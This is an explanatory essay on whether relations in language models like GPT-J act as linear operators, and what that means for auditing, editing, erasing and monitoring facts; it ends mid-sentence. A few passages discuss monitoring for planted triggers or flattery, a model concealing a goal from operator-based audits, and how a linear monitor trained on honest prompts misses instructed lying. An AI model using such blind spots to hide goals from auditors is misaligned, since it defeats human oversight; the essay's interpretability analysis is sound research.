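# If relations are linear operators: consequences for auditing and editing what a language model knows

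## Relations, hidden states and linear operators

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. It also learns facts from the large amounts of text it is trained on. Given the words "Miles Davis plays the", GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters released in 2021, continues with "trumpet". This fact has a subject (Miles Davis), a relation (plays the instrument) and an object (trumpet).

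Nobody programmed GPT-J with the fact that Miles Davis plays the trumpet, and none of its six billion parameters is labelled. This is a problem for an auditor, someone who wants to check, correct or remove what a model knows without having to trust its answers. Asking the model what Miles Davis plays shows only how it responds to one wording of the question. It would be more useful to have a formula that leads from the model's internal vector for Miles Davis to "trumpet" and, by the same steps, from its vector for Carol Jantsch to "tuba". The auditor could apply the formula to any musician, and perhaps run it backwards to change an answer.

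Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, found formulas of this kind that work for most subjects in about half of the 47 relations they tried. Each formula just multiplies a vector by a matrix and then adds a constant vector. How useful the formulas are to an auditor depends on what they correspond to inside the model.

### From a name to an answer

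A model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words; GPT-J has a vocabulary of about 50,000. It looks up a vector for each token (the token's embedding) and passes these vectors through a stack of layers, 28 of them in GPT-J. The vector that the model holds for a token at a given layer is the token's hidden state, in GPT-J a list of 4,096 numbers. Each layer adds two updates to it:

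> new hidden state = old hidden state + attention update + MLP update

Only the attention update brings in information from other positions in the text. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) update comes from a small network inside the layer, which applies a nonlinear function and uses information from the current position alone. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final token's hidden state by another matrix to score every token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities.

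In models of this type, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The hidden state at "Davis" can therefore draw on "Miles" but not on "plays the", which comes later. Whatever it contains about Miles Davis got there before the model processed the question.

The hidden state at a subject's last token contains a good deal of information about the subject. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied GPT-J and GPT-2 on about 1,200 prompts each, all of which the model completed correctly. They took this hidden state, scored the vocabulary with it as if it were the model's final state, and counted how many of the top 50 tokens occur in Wikipedia passages about the subject. The share rose through the layers to nearly half. For the composer Ferruccio Busoni, GPT-J's list included "music", "piano" and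 "composition". When they switched off ten consecutive early MLP updates in GPT-2, the share fell by about 88 per cent, while switching off the attention updates instead reduced it by less than 30 per cent. This suggests that the early MLP layers add most of the information about a subject's attributes.

Information about the relation reaches the last position of the prompt before the subject's attributes do. Geva and colleagues showed this by blocking the last position from attending to particular words and measuring the probability of the right answer. Blocking the relation's words lowered that probability in earlier layers, while blocking the subject lowered it in the middle and upper layers, by up to 60 per cent. In 68 per cent of the GPT-2 prompts, at least one attention update to the last position already had the eventual answer as its top token. That answer ranked about 1,000th on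 average in the subject's own hidden state, so attention did more than copy the state's top-ranked tokens. The researchers concede that scoring the vocabulary with an intermediate hidden state only approximates what the state encodes, especially in early layers.

Part of the answer comes from the relation rather than the subject. Attention layers consist of parallel units called heads, and *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) identifies heads that attend to the words of the relation and raise the scores of many objects that would suit it, largely regardless of the subject. For "plays the instrument", such heads should raise the scores of instruments in general. Preliminary results in the same paper suggest that these heads depend more on the subject in larger models.

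### Linear maps, and an older idea

A linear map multiplies a vector by a matrix. Each number in the output is a weighted sum of the numbers in the input, and the matrix contains the weights. Doubling the input doubles the output, and the output for a sum of two vectors is the sum of their outputs. A linear map cannot include a step such as "if this entry is negative, ignore it", which an MLP layer does contain. An affine map is a linear map plus a constant vector. In much of the literature, "linear" covers both.

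The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in its output. A matrix acting on GPT-J's hidden states can have a rank of up to 4,096. If its rank is only 50, its output depends on only 50 weighted sums of the hidden state's entries, so two hidden states with the same 50 sums give the same output, however much they otherwise differ.

The Jacobian extends the idea of a slope to vectors. The slope of a curve at a point measures how much the output changes for a small change in the input. When the input and output are both lists of numbers, each pair of an input entry and an output entry has its own slope, and the Jacobian is the matrix of these slopes. It describes a nonlinear function well near the point where it is computed, but may describe it badly elsewhere.

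The idea that a relation might be a matrix predates today's language models. *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts using Linear Relational Embedding* (Paccanaro and Hinton, 2000) illustrated it with arithmetic on the digits 0 to 9, where counting wraps round after 9. If the ten digits are spaced evenly on a circle, 36 degrees apart, the relation "+3" is a rotation by 108 degrees, which is a linear map. It takes 4, at 144 degrees, to 7, at 252 degrees, and the same matrix takes 9 to 2.

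Their system learned both the vectors and the matrices from examples. Minimising only the distance between the matrix's output and the right answer fails, because the vectors and matrices can all shrink to zero, so the training objective also rewarded distance from the wrong answers. The system trained on 70 of the 90 possible facts about the digits and completed all 90. In *Learning Distributed Representations by Mapping Concepts and Relations into a Linear Space*, Paccanaro and Hinton also tested it on two small family trees with 112 facts, such as who is whose aunt, and reported perfect answers even with 12 of the facts left out of training. The method made mistakes on a larger, real family tree, mostly by treating "brother of" as "son of the parents of", which makes every man his own brother. It had no mechanism for excluding the person whose brothers were being sought. Paccanaro and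 Hinton (2001) later applied the method to trees and lists in *Learning Hierarchical Structures with Linear Relational Embedding*.

In that system, the matrix multiplication was the whole computation because its designers built it that way. Designers of language models impose no such requirement, but Hernandez and colleagues asked whether training had still produced something close to matrix multiplication.

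### Building the relation operator

In the prompt "Miles Davis plays the", let *s* be the hidden state at "Davis" after some intermediate layer, and let *o* be the final-layer hidden state at "the", from which the model produces "trumpet". With the surrounding text fixed, the remaining layers compute a function *F* such that *o* = *F*(*s*). *F* is highly nonlinear, and Hernandez and colleagues approximate it in four steps.

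**Expand around one subject.** Choose a reference subject, say Carol Jantsch, with hidden state *s*₀. Compute *F*(*s*₀) by running the model, and the Jacobian *W* at *s*₀ by differentiating it. For a hidden state *s* near *s*₀,

> *F*(*s*) ≈ *F*(*s*₀) + *W*(*s* − *s*₀)

This is a first-order Taylor expansion: start from a known value and follow the slope.

**Collect the constants.** Only one term on the right depends on *s*. Gathering the others gives an affine map:

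> *F*(*s*) ≈ *Ws* + *b*, where *b* = *F*(*s*₀) − *Ws*₀

A single reference point would tie the map to one musician, so Hernandez and colleagues compute *W* and *b* for eight subjects of the relation and average the results. For each subject, the prompt also lists the other seven with their objects, so that the model is more likely to name an instrument than to continue in some other way. Eight was the most that fitted on one of their graphics cards, and the scores level off after about five. The averaging assumes, as they state, that if *F* is an affine map plus a nonlinear remainder, the remainder and its slope both average to zero across subjects. A remainder that pushes every subject the same way would end up in the operator.

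**Rescale.** The finished relation operator, which the literature calls a linear relational embedding or LRE, has one more constant:

> operator(*s*) = *βWs* + *b*

*β* is needed because of layer normalisation, which brings each vector to a standard scale before the next part of the network uses it. A longer *s* therefore does not produce a correspondingly longer *o*, and the Jacobian can have the direction of a change right but its size wrong. The evidence that the size is too small is empirical. For pairs of subjects in four relations, the actual change in *F* was between 2.5 and 4.3 times what *W* predicted. Hernandez and colleagues therefore chose one value of *β* for each model, 2.25 for GPT-J. On average across relations, the operator matched GPT-J's answer 17 per cent of the time with *β* at 0, which leaves only the constant, 43 per cent with *β* at 1, and 59 per cent with *β* at 2.25.

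An equivalent way of looking at the operator shows why so dull a constant makes such a difference. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, write it as an average over the reference subjects *sᵢ*, each with its Jacobian *Jᵢ*:

> operator(*s*) = mean of [*F*(*sᵢ*) + *βJᵢ*(*s* − *sᵢ*)]

The first term is the same for every subject. Without scaling, it dominates, and the operator gives much the same object for everyone. A larger *β* strengthens the part that distinguishes Miles Davis from the reference musicians. Their version differs slightly from the original because *β* also enters the constant. They also select *β* separately for each relation and attribute this protocol to Hernandez and colleagues, who in fact fixed it once per model. The value chosen for GPT-J also varies between studies. *Linear Relational Decoding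 of Morphology in Language Models* (Xia and Kalita, 2025) tested the model on another set of relations and settled on 7 rather than 2.25. Scores from different papers are therefore not strictly comparable.

Xia and Kalita also point out that a Taylor expansion requires only that *F* be differentiable, which a neural network nearly always is. One can therefore compute an operator for any relation, including relations for which it is useless, so the existence of *W* and *b* is not evidence of linearity. That evidence has to come from testing the operator on subjects that were not used to compute *W* and *b*.

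### Faithfulness and causality

Faithfulness is the share of new subjects for which the operator and the full model have the same top token. For example, one feeds the hidden state for Cat Stevens into the operator, applies the model's usual output step to the result, and checks whether the top token is "guitar", as it is when the whole model runs. The operator is compared with the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. Hernandez and colleagues test only subjects for which the model gives the correct object, so in their figures an operator that matches the model is also correct. Rohweder and colleagues keep the subjects that the model gets wrong, so reproducing the model's mistakes raises an operator's faithfulness score.

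A high score also means less when a relation has few possible objects. If there are only two, an operator can be faithful by narrowing its output to those two, using little information from the subject's hidden state. For this reason, Hernandez and colleagues plot a random-guessing baseline next to each score.

Faithfulness could be high even if the model produced its answers by some other route. The causality score addresses this by intervening. Suppose the aim is to make GPT-J say that Miles Davis plays the guitar. Let *s*′ and *o*′ be the two hidden states for Cat Stevens, whose object is "guitar". If the operator is right about both men, subtracting one equation from the other removes the constant *b* and leaves a relation between differences, which one can solve for the change that *s* needs:

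> Δ*s* = *W*⁺(*o*′ − *o*)

The edit adds Δ*s* to the hidden state at "Davis", and the remaining layers run as usual. The edit succeeds if "guitar" is now the top token. The causality score is the share of edits that succeed.

*W*⁺ is a low-rank inverse of *W*. A full inverse would divide each direction by how strongly *W* scales it, so noise from the weakest directions would overwhelm the rest. Hernandez and colleagues therefore keep only the strongest directions, between 17 and 243 depending on the relation. They also leave *β* out of the formula because larger edits worked better. On GPT-J, this makes the edit 2.25 times as large as their own operator implies.

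On GPT-J the causality score averages 81 per cent, well above the 59 per cent for faithfulness. To be faithful, the operator has to replace all the later layers by itself, whereas in an edit it only supplies the direction in which to change *s*, and the model's own nonlinear layers compute the output. For selected relations, Hernandez and colleagues compared their edits with the crude alternative of replacing *s* by *s*′ outright, and the success rates were close at every layer. The causality score is good evidence that *W* has found directions the model uses. It provides little evidence about the constant *b*, which cancels out, and does not show that the path from *s* to *o* is linear throughout.

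Both scores use only the object's first token. This hardly matters for "trumpet", but it matters a lot for the relation between people and their universities. The 69 universities in the dataset of Hernandez and colleagues have only 37 different first tokens, and Rohweder and colleagues count 29 that begin with "University". If a model and an operator both produce "University", they count as agreeing, even if they would have gone on to name different universities. In 26 of the 47 relations, however, the first token identifies every object uniquely, and the average across relations is 93 per cent.

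### Readout, computation and storage

Hernandez and colleagues call their finding a "knowledge representation strategy", but their experiments concern decoding facts from hidden states. The difference matters to an auditor because "the model represents this relation linearly" can mean that someone can read the object out of a hidden state with a linear map, that the model itself computes the object by something close to a linear map, or that the fact is stored in a linear form. All three were true of Paccanaro and Hinton's system, because it consisted only of vectors and matrices. In a language model, some can be true while others are false.

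**Linear readout** is a property of the hidden states. Weighted sums of their entries can distinguish the vectors for trumpeters, guitarists and tubists. Researchers usually test for it with a linear probe, a small classifier they train on hidden states with known labels. A successful probe shows that the information is present but not that the model uses it, because the researchers, not the model, supplied the map from hidden states to labels.

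**Linear computation** is a claim about what the later layers do with the hidden state. The relation operator is better evidence for this claim than a probe, because its matrix comes from the model's own derivatives rather than from training on the answers. But the operator describes only the net effect of many layers on the subjects tested, and the individual steps may still be nonlinear. It also holds the relation fixed, so a model could switch between relations in a highly nonlinear way and still look linear within each one.

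In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) trained a one-layer model on random facts about 4,096 subjects, with up to 16 relations. With enough dimensions, each subject's embedding became roughly a sum of vectors, one for each of its objects, and a separate linear map for each relation could read out the right object almost perfectly. The model itself, however, selected the object with a small MLP that acted as a nonlinear gate controlled by the relation.

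**Linear storage** is a claim about where and in what form a model stores a fact when it is not being queried. In the same experiments, the researchers froze the MLP and wrote embeddings for a new set of random facts. The model answered many of them correctly without retraining, so the embeddings held the facts and the MLP held only a procedure for selecting among them. When the researchers froze the embeddings at random values and trained the rest, the model could still learn every fact, though it needed more dimensions, and linear readout from the embeddings fell to chance. A model's answers are therefore weak evidence of how it stores facts, because two models could give identical answers while one kept its facts in linearly readable embeddings and the other kept them in its later weights.

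Large pretrained models may well combine the two arrangements. Rohweder and colleagues suggest that lookup in the early and middle layers fills the subject's hidden state with attributes, and that the relation then selects from these. Ravfogel and colleagues trained linear probes at every layer of five newer models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B, and their results fit this account. Objects became easier to decode through the middle layers, and decoding worked best roughly 50 to 80 per cent of the way through the model. For these five models, though, the evidence is only correlational.

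The relation operator acts on the subject's hidden state after enrichment. When Hernandez and colleagues applied it to the raw embedding instead, faithfulness was much lower. *W* and *b* come from eight other musicians, so they contain nothing about Miles Davis. If the operator returns "trumpet", that information was already in the hidden state at "Davis", and the operator doesn't show which weights put it there.

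## The case that linear relations make knowledge cheap to inspect and change

Suppose a relation operator were exact, so that multiplying any musician's hidden state by *W* and adding *b* always gave the state from which the model produces its answer. An auditor could then use a little matrix algebra to look up a musician's instrument, change it, remove it or watch for it while the model is running. Different researchers hold different parts of this optimistic view of linear relations.

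Hernandez and colleagues suggest that relation operators could reveal a model's internal biases and errors and might help reduce them, but warn that changes to hidden states may be superficial. In *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, Chanin, Hunter and Camburu (2023) turn the operators into classifiers and edits, but say that these offer no robust way to correct a model's errors. Hernandez, Li and Andreas (2023) use the boldest language in *Inspecting and Editing Knowledge Representations in Language Models*, where they present REMEDI, a method that learns its edits by training, as a step towards tools that "monitor and control language generation".

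### Four uses of one equation

With the rescaling factor *β* absorbed into *W*, the operator is

> *o* = *Ws* + *b*

Suppose hidden states have only three numbers, and Miles Davis's is *s* = (1, 0, 5). The first two numbers represent his instrument, with (1, 0) for trumpet and (0, 1) for guitar, and the third represents everything else the model holds about him. If *W* picks out the first two numbers and *b* is zero, then *o* = (1, 0), or trumpet.

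Reading a fact takes one multiplication. The auditor computes *Ws* + *b*, gets (1, 0), and looks up the matching instrument, "trumpet". The same *W* and *b* work for every other musician, and the auditor can give the model just a name, without asking what the musician plays. Hernandez and colleagues used this principle to build the attribute lens, which applies a relation operator to the hidden state at each layer and displays the most likely object. It is meant to show when the model retrieves a fact, including a fact that never reaches the output.

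Editing uses the formula from the causality test. To turn the trumpeter into a guitarist, the auditor needs the output to change by *o*′ − *o* = (−1, 1), and computes

> Δ*s* = *W*⁺(*o*′ − *o*) = (−1, 1, 0)

The new hidden state is (0, 1, 5). Other changes, such as (−1, 1, 100), would also have produced "guitar", because the third number doesn't affect the output of *W*. The pseudoinverse of *W*, *W*⁺, gives the shortest change that works, so the third number stays at 5.

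Erasing needs no replacement object. The product *W*⁺*Ws* is the part of *s* that affects the operator's output, here (1, 0, 0), and the auditor subtracts it:

> *s* − *W*⁺*Ws* = (0, 0, 5)

Mathematicians call this a projection. The operator now returns *b* for Miles Davis and for anyone else given the same treatment, so its output no longer separates trumpeters from guitarists. The auditor can apply one projection to all subjects without knowing what anyone plays. Erasure follows from the algebra, but none of these three papers proposes it. Chanin and colleagues come closest, because half of their edit subtracts the old object.

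Monitoring means computing the first two numbers while the model is in use. If they indicate a trumpet but the model writes "guitar", the processing between the hidden state and the output is worth checking. *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2025) explains why such a mismatch might be informative. Models sometimes give answers unfaithful to the text in front of them, for example because they flatter the user or because someone has planted a hidden trigger. Feng and colleagues hypothesise that the model's hidden states still represent the text faithfully, and they try to decode statements such as WorksAs(Greg, nurse) from them. They use probes of their own design, but a relation operator could do the same job if their hypothesis holds.

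### From operators to directions

An auditor may care about only one object, for instance whether the model represents a given person as a trumpeter. Chanin and colleagues derive a direction for each object by inverting the operator. They collect prompts to which the model correctly answers "trumpet", compute *W*⁺(*o* − *b*) for each, average the results, and scale the average to length one to get what they call a linear relational concept. In the three-number example, the direction for trumpet is (1, 0, 0) and the direction for guitar is (0, 1, 0).

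One classifies a new subject by multiplying its hidden state by each direction, entry by entry, adding up the products, and choosing the direction with the largest sum. For Miles Davis, the sums are 1 for trumpet and 0 for guitar. To change his instrument to guitar, one subtracts the trumpet direction from his hidden state *s* and adds the guitar direction, which moves *s* along (−1, 1, 0), as the pseudoinverse did. Directions scaled to length one don't indicate how far to move, so Chanin and colleagues set the step to a fixed fraction of the hidden state's length, 5 per cent for GPT-J, and repeat the edit at every layer.

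The operator is now only an intermediate product, so it no longer has to predict the first token of the answer. Chanin and colleagues instead use it to predict the average hidden state over all the object's tokens, at a layer before the last. "Bill Gates" and "Bill Clinton" can then have different directions even though they share a first token. However, a set of concept directions contains only the objects for which someone supplied examples, whereas a relation operator can in principle return an instrument that none of its reference musicians plays.

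REMEDI dispenses with the relation operator. It starts from a description in words, such as "plays the oboe", and averages the model's hidden states over those words to get a vector *a*. A matrix *M* and a constant *c*, both learned in training, turn *a* into something to add to the subject:

> new *s* = *s* + *Ma* + *c*

Each training example pairs an attribute with a text it should affect. If John plays the oboe, "John went to work at" should continue with a phrase such as "the concert hall". Training raises the probability of that continuation and, where the model already holds a conflicting fact, lowers the probability of the old answer. It also penalises any change in the model's predictions for the words between "John" and the answer. This penalty is REMEDI's protection against side effects, but it covers only those words.

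The vector *Ma* + *c* can also serve as a probe. Hernandez, Li and Andreas compute one vector for "is located in London" and another for "is located in Arizona", and check which is better aligned with the model's hidden state for London Bridge. If the vector for the wrong location is better aligned, they predict that the model will answer wrongly. The user must already know the right answer and a plausible wrong one, and must have suitable training data (they train on 5,000 examples). They list these requirements as limitations.

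REMEDI rests on a weaker premise than the equation *o* = *Ws* + *b*. It requires that facts can be added to a subject's hidden state, but it does not require the later layers to be close to affine. REMEDI could therefore still work for a relation with no usable operator.

Hernandez, Li and Andreas also argue for changing hidden states rather than weights. A change to the weights affects every later use of the model and can also affect similar subjects, whereas their edit affects one mention of one subject and is applied only when the user wants it. But anyone who runs the same weights without the edit gets the old fact back. This is a minor problem for correcting a chatbot's answers, but a serious one for removing dangerous knowledge from a model that others can download.

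### What a low rank buys

The full matrix *W* for one relation in GPT-J has 4,096 × 4,096 entries. Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* that this is more than 16 million numbers for one relation and about 1.6 billion for a hundred, over a quarter of the size of GPT-J. If *W* has rank 50, it is the product of a 4,096 × 50 matrix and a 50 × 4,096 matrix, which together have about 410,000 numbers. Monitoring requires only the second matrix and takes 50 weighted sums per token, or about 205,000 multiplications, while GPT-J needs roughly six billion to process the token.

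Building the operator takes more computation than using it, because the Jacobian requires derivatives through many layers for every reference subject. In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) avoid this step. They run the model twice on each text, once with the text alone and once with a question about it added. They then train a linear layer to predict, from the first run, the probabilities that the model gives to a short list of answers in the second. The training targets are the model's own outputs, so the method doesn't require a list of true facts. However, the result is a trained probe, which is weaker evidence about the model's own computation than an operator built from the Jacobian.

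Low rank also limits the damage an edit can do. With a rank of 50, an edit changes *s* in 50 dimensions and leaves the other 4,046 unchanged, so erasure removes about 1 per cent of the dimensions. If *W* had full rank, *W*⁺*W* would leave every vector unchanged, and subtracting *W*⁺*Ws* from *s* would give (0, 0, 0), erasing everything else about Miles Davis along with his instrument.

Real operators also have many weak directions, which Hernandez and colleagues cut out of their inverse. A small change to the example shows why. Suppose *W* had a third output equal to one hundredth of the input's third number, which makes *o* = (1, 0, 0.05). A real guitarist would differ from Miles Davis in more than instrument, so let the target *o*′ be (0, 1, 0.15). An exact inverse divides the difference of 0.1 by 0.01 and moves the input's third number from 5 to 15. Ignoring the weak direction gives (0,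 1, 5) again.

That cut is right for editing but may be wrong for erasing, because a projection that removes only the strong directions leaves the weak one in place, along with any information it carries about the object. An auditor therefore has reason to choose a low rank for a clean edit, but a higher rank for thorough erasure, accepting more collateral loss.

### Why relations must read separate directions

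We can add a second relation to the example, the town where the musician was born, whose operator returns the sum of the first and third numbers. For Miles Davis that is 1 + 5 = 6, which can stand for Alton, Illinois. After the edit from trumpet to guitar, his hidden state is (0, 1, 5) and the sum is 0 + 5 = 5, which stands for a different town. The auditor's edit to his instrument also changed his birthplace, and no check on instruments would reveal it. Erasing the instrument has the same effect on the birthplace.

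Call the second operator's matrix *V*. An edit made with *W*⁺ is safe for the second relation, whatever the old and new objects, only if

> *VW*⁺ = 0

This means the directions *V* reads are at right angles to the directions *W* reads. Being different isn't enough. No combination of the first two numbers gives the sum of the first and third, so the two relations read different information, but the edit still disturbs the second relation.

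An auditor who knows about *V* can compensate by changing *s* by (−1, 1, 1) instead of (−1, 1, 0). The result is (0, 1, 6), which reads as guitar and still reads as Alton. So a precise edit can exist even when the pseudoinverse doesn't find it. But the auditor has to know every relation that needs protection. A third relation that reads only the third number, for example, would change from 5 to 6.

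Space is also limited, since GPT-J's 4,096 dimensions can hold at most 81 relations of rank 50 that are all at right angles to one another. This limit is less severe than it sounds, because only relations that apply to the same subjects need to be kept apart. For example, the birthplace relation can share dimensions with relations that apply only to chemical elements.

There is some theoretical reason to hope that hidden states divide into separate components. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that relation operators may exist because subject vectors have one decodable component per object, as in their one-layer model. These components need not be at right angles, however. Christ and colleagues report that operators for different relations often extract the same broad property, such as a country, and they use this overlap to store many operators together in a compact form. The overlap makes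 inspection even easier, but edits along shared directions are more likely to change other facts too.

Complete separation would not be ideal either. If "plays the instrument" and "plays an instrument of the family" read separate directions, changing Miles Davis's instrument from trumpet to guitar would leave him recorded as a brass player, although a guitar is not a brass instrument. A good edit should leave unrelated facts alone and update related ones, but the equation *o* = *Ws* + *b* does not specify which facts are related.

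### What the view has to assume

The algebra is sound. Its use on a real model depends on several further assumptions.

1. The relation is close to affine for the subjects the auditor cares about. Hernandez and colleagues themselves say that this fails for some relations. Rohweder and colleagues favour the explanation that an operator's faithfulness depends on how readily the subject evokes the answer, so that differences between relations largely reflect the entities they involve. If so, an operator that works for famous musicians may fail for obscure ones.

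2. Unrelated relations read directions that are close to perpendicular, or the auditor knows which ones overlap.

3. An object that one can read from the subject's hidden state is something the model knows, and what it knows is there to be read. Chanin and colleagues doubt both halves. GPT-J names Clint Eastwood as the father of almost any invented person called Eastwood, which looks like a guess from the surname. And attention may bring some facts directly to the position where the model answers, without their ever entering the subject's hidden state.

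4. Changing the object changes what the model believes, and not only the next word. The new fact would have to survive rewording and show up in its consequences.

5. Once the directions that *W* reads are gone, the knowledge is gone. This requires that no nonlinear function can recover the object from what remains, and that later layers do not fetch it again from earlier tokens or from the weights.

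6. Facts can be handled one relation at a time, or operators can be chained. To find the capital of the country where Miles Davis was born, one would like to feed the output of one operator into the next. But *Ws* + *b* approximates a final-layer state, and the next operator expects a state from an intermediate layer.

7. What the auditor wants to monitor can be written as a relation with known examples. That is easy for instruments. Hernandez and colleagues build *W* from prompts to which the model gives the object, and a model that conceals a goal may not give anyone such prompts.

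## The case that linear readouts miss storage and complex reasoning

Sceptics raise two objections to this programme that people often confuse. In the storage objection, they accept that a linear map can read Miles Davis's instrument from the model's hidden state for his name, but argue that this is no evidence of where the model stores the fact. In the computation objection, they argue that what an auditor most needs to know, such as what a model will do under some condition, depends on steps that no linear map can perform.

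Either objection could be right without the other. A model might look up facts through nonlinear layers and then represent every conclusion in a linearly readable form, or it might store all its facts in linear form and combine them nonlinearly.

### Two ways to store a fact

In *associative* storage, the weights hold the facts and the subjects' vectors are arbitrary. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, give each subject a random vector *e* of length one and each object a random vector *u*. One can then store facts by adding up one matrix per fact:

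> *A* = *u*(trumpet) *e*(Davis)ᵀ + *u*(tuba) *e*(Jantsch)ᵀ + …

Each term is an outer product, a table of every entry of one vector multiplied by every entry of the other. To look up Miles Davis, one multiplies *A* by his vector:

> *A e*(Davis) = *u*(trumpet) [*e*(Davis) · *e*(Davis)] + *u*(tuba) [*e*(Jantsch) · *e*(Davis)] + …

The first bracket is 1. Random vectors with many dimensions are nearly at right angles to each other, so the other brackets are close to 0 and the result is roughly *u*(trumpet). Nichani and colleagues prove that a matrix can hold a number of facts roughly proportional to its number of entries if no two subjects share an object. They prove a similar result for an MLP.

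This lookup is linear, but *A* is very different from a relation operator because it has a separate term for each musician and returns noise for any musician without one. If subjects' vectors are random, an operator built from eight musicians won't work for a ninth.

In *geometric* storage, the subjects' vectors hold the facts. The proof that accompanies the experiments of Ravfogel and colleagues shows how little the rest of the network then has to do. With two relations, the vectors are

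> Miles Davis = (trumpet, Alton, 0)
>
> "plays the instrument" = (0, 0, 1)
>
> "was born in" = (0, 0, 2)

where "trumpet" and "Alton" each stand for a block of +1s and −1s. For a question about his instrument, attention adds the first two vectors to get (trumpet, Alton, 1). The MLP then computes a penalty for each block, which is 0 if the block's position matches the relation's number and at least 2 if it doesn't, and replaces every entry *x* in the block by

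> max(0, *x* − penalty) − max(0, −*x* − penalty)

With a penalty of 0, this returns *x*. With a penalty of 2 or more, both terms are 0 whether *x* is 1 or −1, so the whole block becomes 0. Adding the blocks leaves "trumpet". Nothing in this MLP refers to Miles Davis, so such a network can handle new facts when someone rewrites only the embeddings.

Training can produce a model that stores facts in its embeddings or one that stores them elsewhere, but the second kind needs more dimensions. For 16 relations, the models of Ravfogel and colleagues needed 128 dimensions with learned embeddings and 512 with embeddings frozen at random values.

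Learned vectors can contain more than the individual facts. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) trained models on a graph in which many chains of equal length start from one root. The models memorised every link separately but saw complete paths for only some of the chains. Given the end point of another chain, they could still produce the path from the root. The first step out of the root is the hard part, because a model with only a table of links would have to trace the whole chain to find it. Noroozizadeh and colleagues explain the result by proposing that training had arranged the vectors so that the product of any two reflects how far apart the points are, even for points that never appeared together. Their evidence comes from artificial graphs, and they can't fully explain why training favours this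 arrangement over a lookup table that is just as compact.

### Why a readout does not settle storage

A lookup in the weights can produce a hidden state from which a linear map reads "trumpet", so an auditor who finds such a map can't conclude that the model stores its facts geometrically. One of the networks that Nichani and colleagues construct has no MLP. An attention head that attends to the subject outputs the sum of the vectors for all the subject's objects, and a head that attends to the relation outputs the sum for all the objects that suit the relation. The right object is the only one in both sums, so it scores highest. For Miles Davis, the first head outputs trumpet + Alton + …, and a linear map could pick out the instrument, even though the vector for Miles Davis is random and the facts are stored in the attention weights.

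It therefore matters where in the network a fact becomes readable. In the pretrained models that Ravfogel and colleagues probed, the mean reciprocal rank for facts about people rose from 0.44 at the embeddings to 0.69 at the best layer. This score is 1 if the right object always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. Some of the 0.44 may come from what a name suggests about a person, such as gender or language. In a one-layer language model that they trained on about 184,000 sentences of the same material, by contrast, linear probes found 71 per cent of the objects from the embeddings and only 52 per cent after the layer. In the large models, the layers in between seem to supply much of the information, which fits the finding of Geva and colleagues that early MLPs enrich the subject's representation.

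The strongest version of the storage objection is that a relation operator describes only the layers after the subject's hidden state. The weights of the earlier layers affect *W* only by determining the points at which one takes the derivative, so an auditor can't use even an operator with perfect faithfulness to identify which of those weights to change.

If those earlier layers are an associative memory, the correction itself is simple:

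> new *A* = *A* + [*u*(guitar) − *u*(trumpet)] *e*(Davis)ᵀ

This changes the answer for Miles Davis and hardly affects the answers for other subjects, because their vectors are nearly at right angles to his. But the auditor has to know *A* and *e*(Davis), and can't get either from the relation operator. Nichani and colleagues also show that a network can shift facts between its attention weights and its MLP without losing accuracy, so the auditor can't tell from correct answers which of the two to edit.

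Noroozizadeh and colleagues suggest that geometric storage could limit editing and unlearning, because the vectors depend on one another. Ravfogel and colleagues had more encouraging results. They could change one attribute in a subject's representation and leave the others mostly intact, but their facts were random and had no connections for an edit to disturb.

It is still unclear which account fits large language models, but their errors might help to settle the question. Ravfogel and colleagues trained models too small to hold all the facts. In one model with learned embeddings, 84 per cent of the errors were other attributes of the right subject, such as answering "Alton" when asked for Miles Davis's instrument. In a model with frozen embeddings and similar accuracy, the figure was 39 per cent. The researchers leave the test on pretrained models to future work.

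The storage objection is a minor problem for reading, monitoring or editing hidden states, but a serious one for changing the weights.

### A property that no linear map can read

The computation objection is about what a model does with its information. Suppose a user tells a model either to answer honestly or to lie, then asks whether a statement is true. Let *a* be +1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false, and let *b* be +1 if the instruction is to be honest and −1 if it is to lie. A model that follows its instructions answers "yes" when the product *ab* is +1 and "no" when it is −1.

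Suppose also that the hidden state represents both features perfectly, each along its own direction:

> *h* = *a***u** + *b***v**

where **u** and **v** are at right angles. A linear map can recover *a* and *b* from *h* without error. But any affine function of *h* that returns a single number has the form *αa* + *βb* + *γ*, and to equal *ab* it would have to satisfy four equations:

| Statement | Instruction | Required equation |
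|---|---|---|
| true (*a* = 1) | be honest (*b* = 1) | *α* + *β* + *γ* = 1 |
| false (*a* = −1) | lie (*b* = −1) | −*α* − *β* + *γ* = 1 |
| true (*a* = 1) | lie (*b* = −1) | *α* − *β* + *γ* = −1 |
| false (*a* = −1) | be honest (*b* = 1) | −*α* + *β* + *γ* = −1 |

Adding the top two equations gives 2*γ* = 2, so *γ* = 1. Adding the bottom two gives 2*γ* = −2, so *γ* = −1. Therefore, no affine function satisfies all the equations.

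Requiring only the right sign doesn't help, because *γ* would then have to be both positive and negative, so a linear classifier can get at most three of the four cases right. Applying several affine maps in a row doesn't help either, because their composition is a single affine map.

If the later layers compute the product *ab*, its slope with respect to *a* is *b*, which is +1 for honest prompts and −1 for prompts that ask for a lie. Suppose all the reference prompts ask for honesty, half of them about true statements and half about false ones. Averaging the Jacobians and constants then gives a relation operator that returns exactly *a*. It is right for every honest prompt and wrong for every prompt that asks for a lie, so an auditor who tested it only on honest prompts would find no errors. If the reference prompts cover all four cases equally, the slopes cancel out and the operator always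 returns 0.

Conditional choice has the same structure. "If *b* is +1, output *x*; otherwise, output *y*" is equivalent to

> (*x* + *y*)/2 + *b*(*x* − *y*)/2

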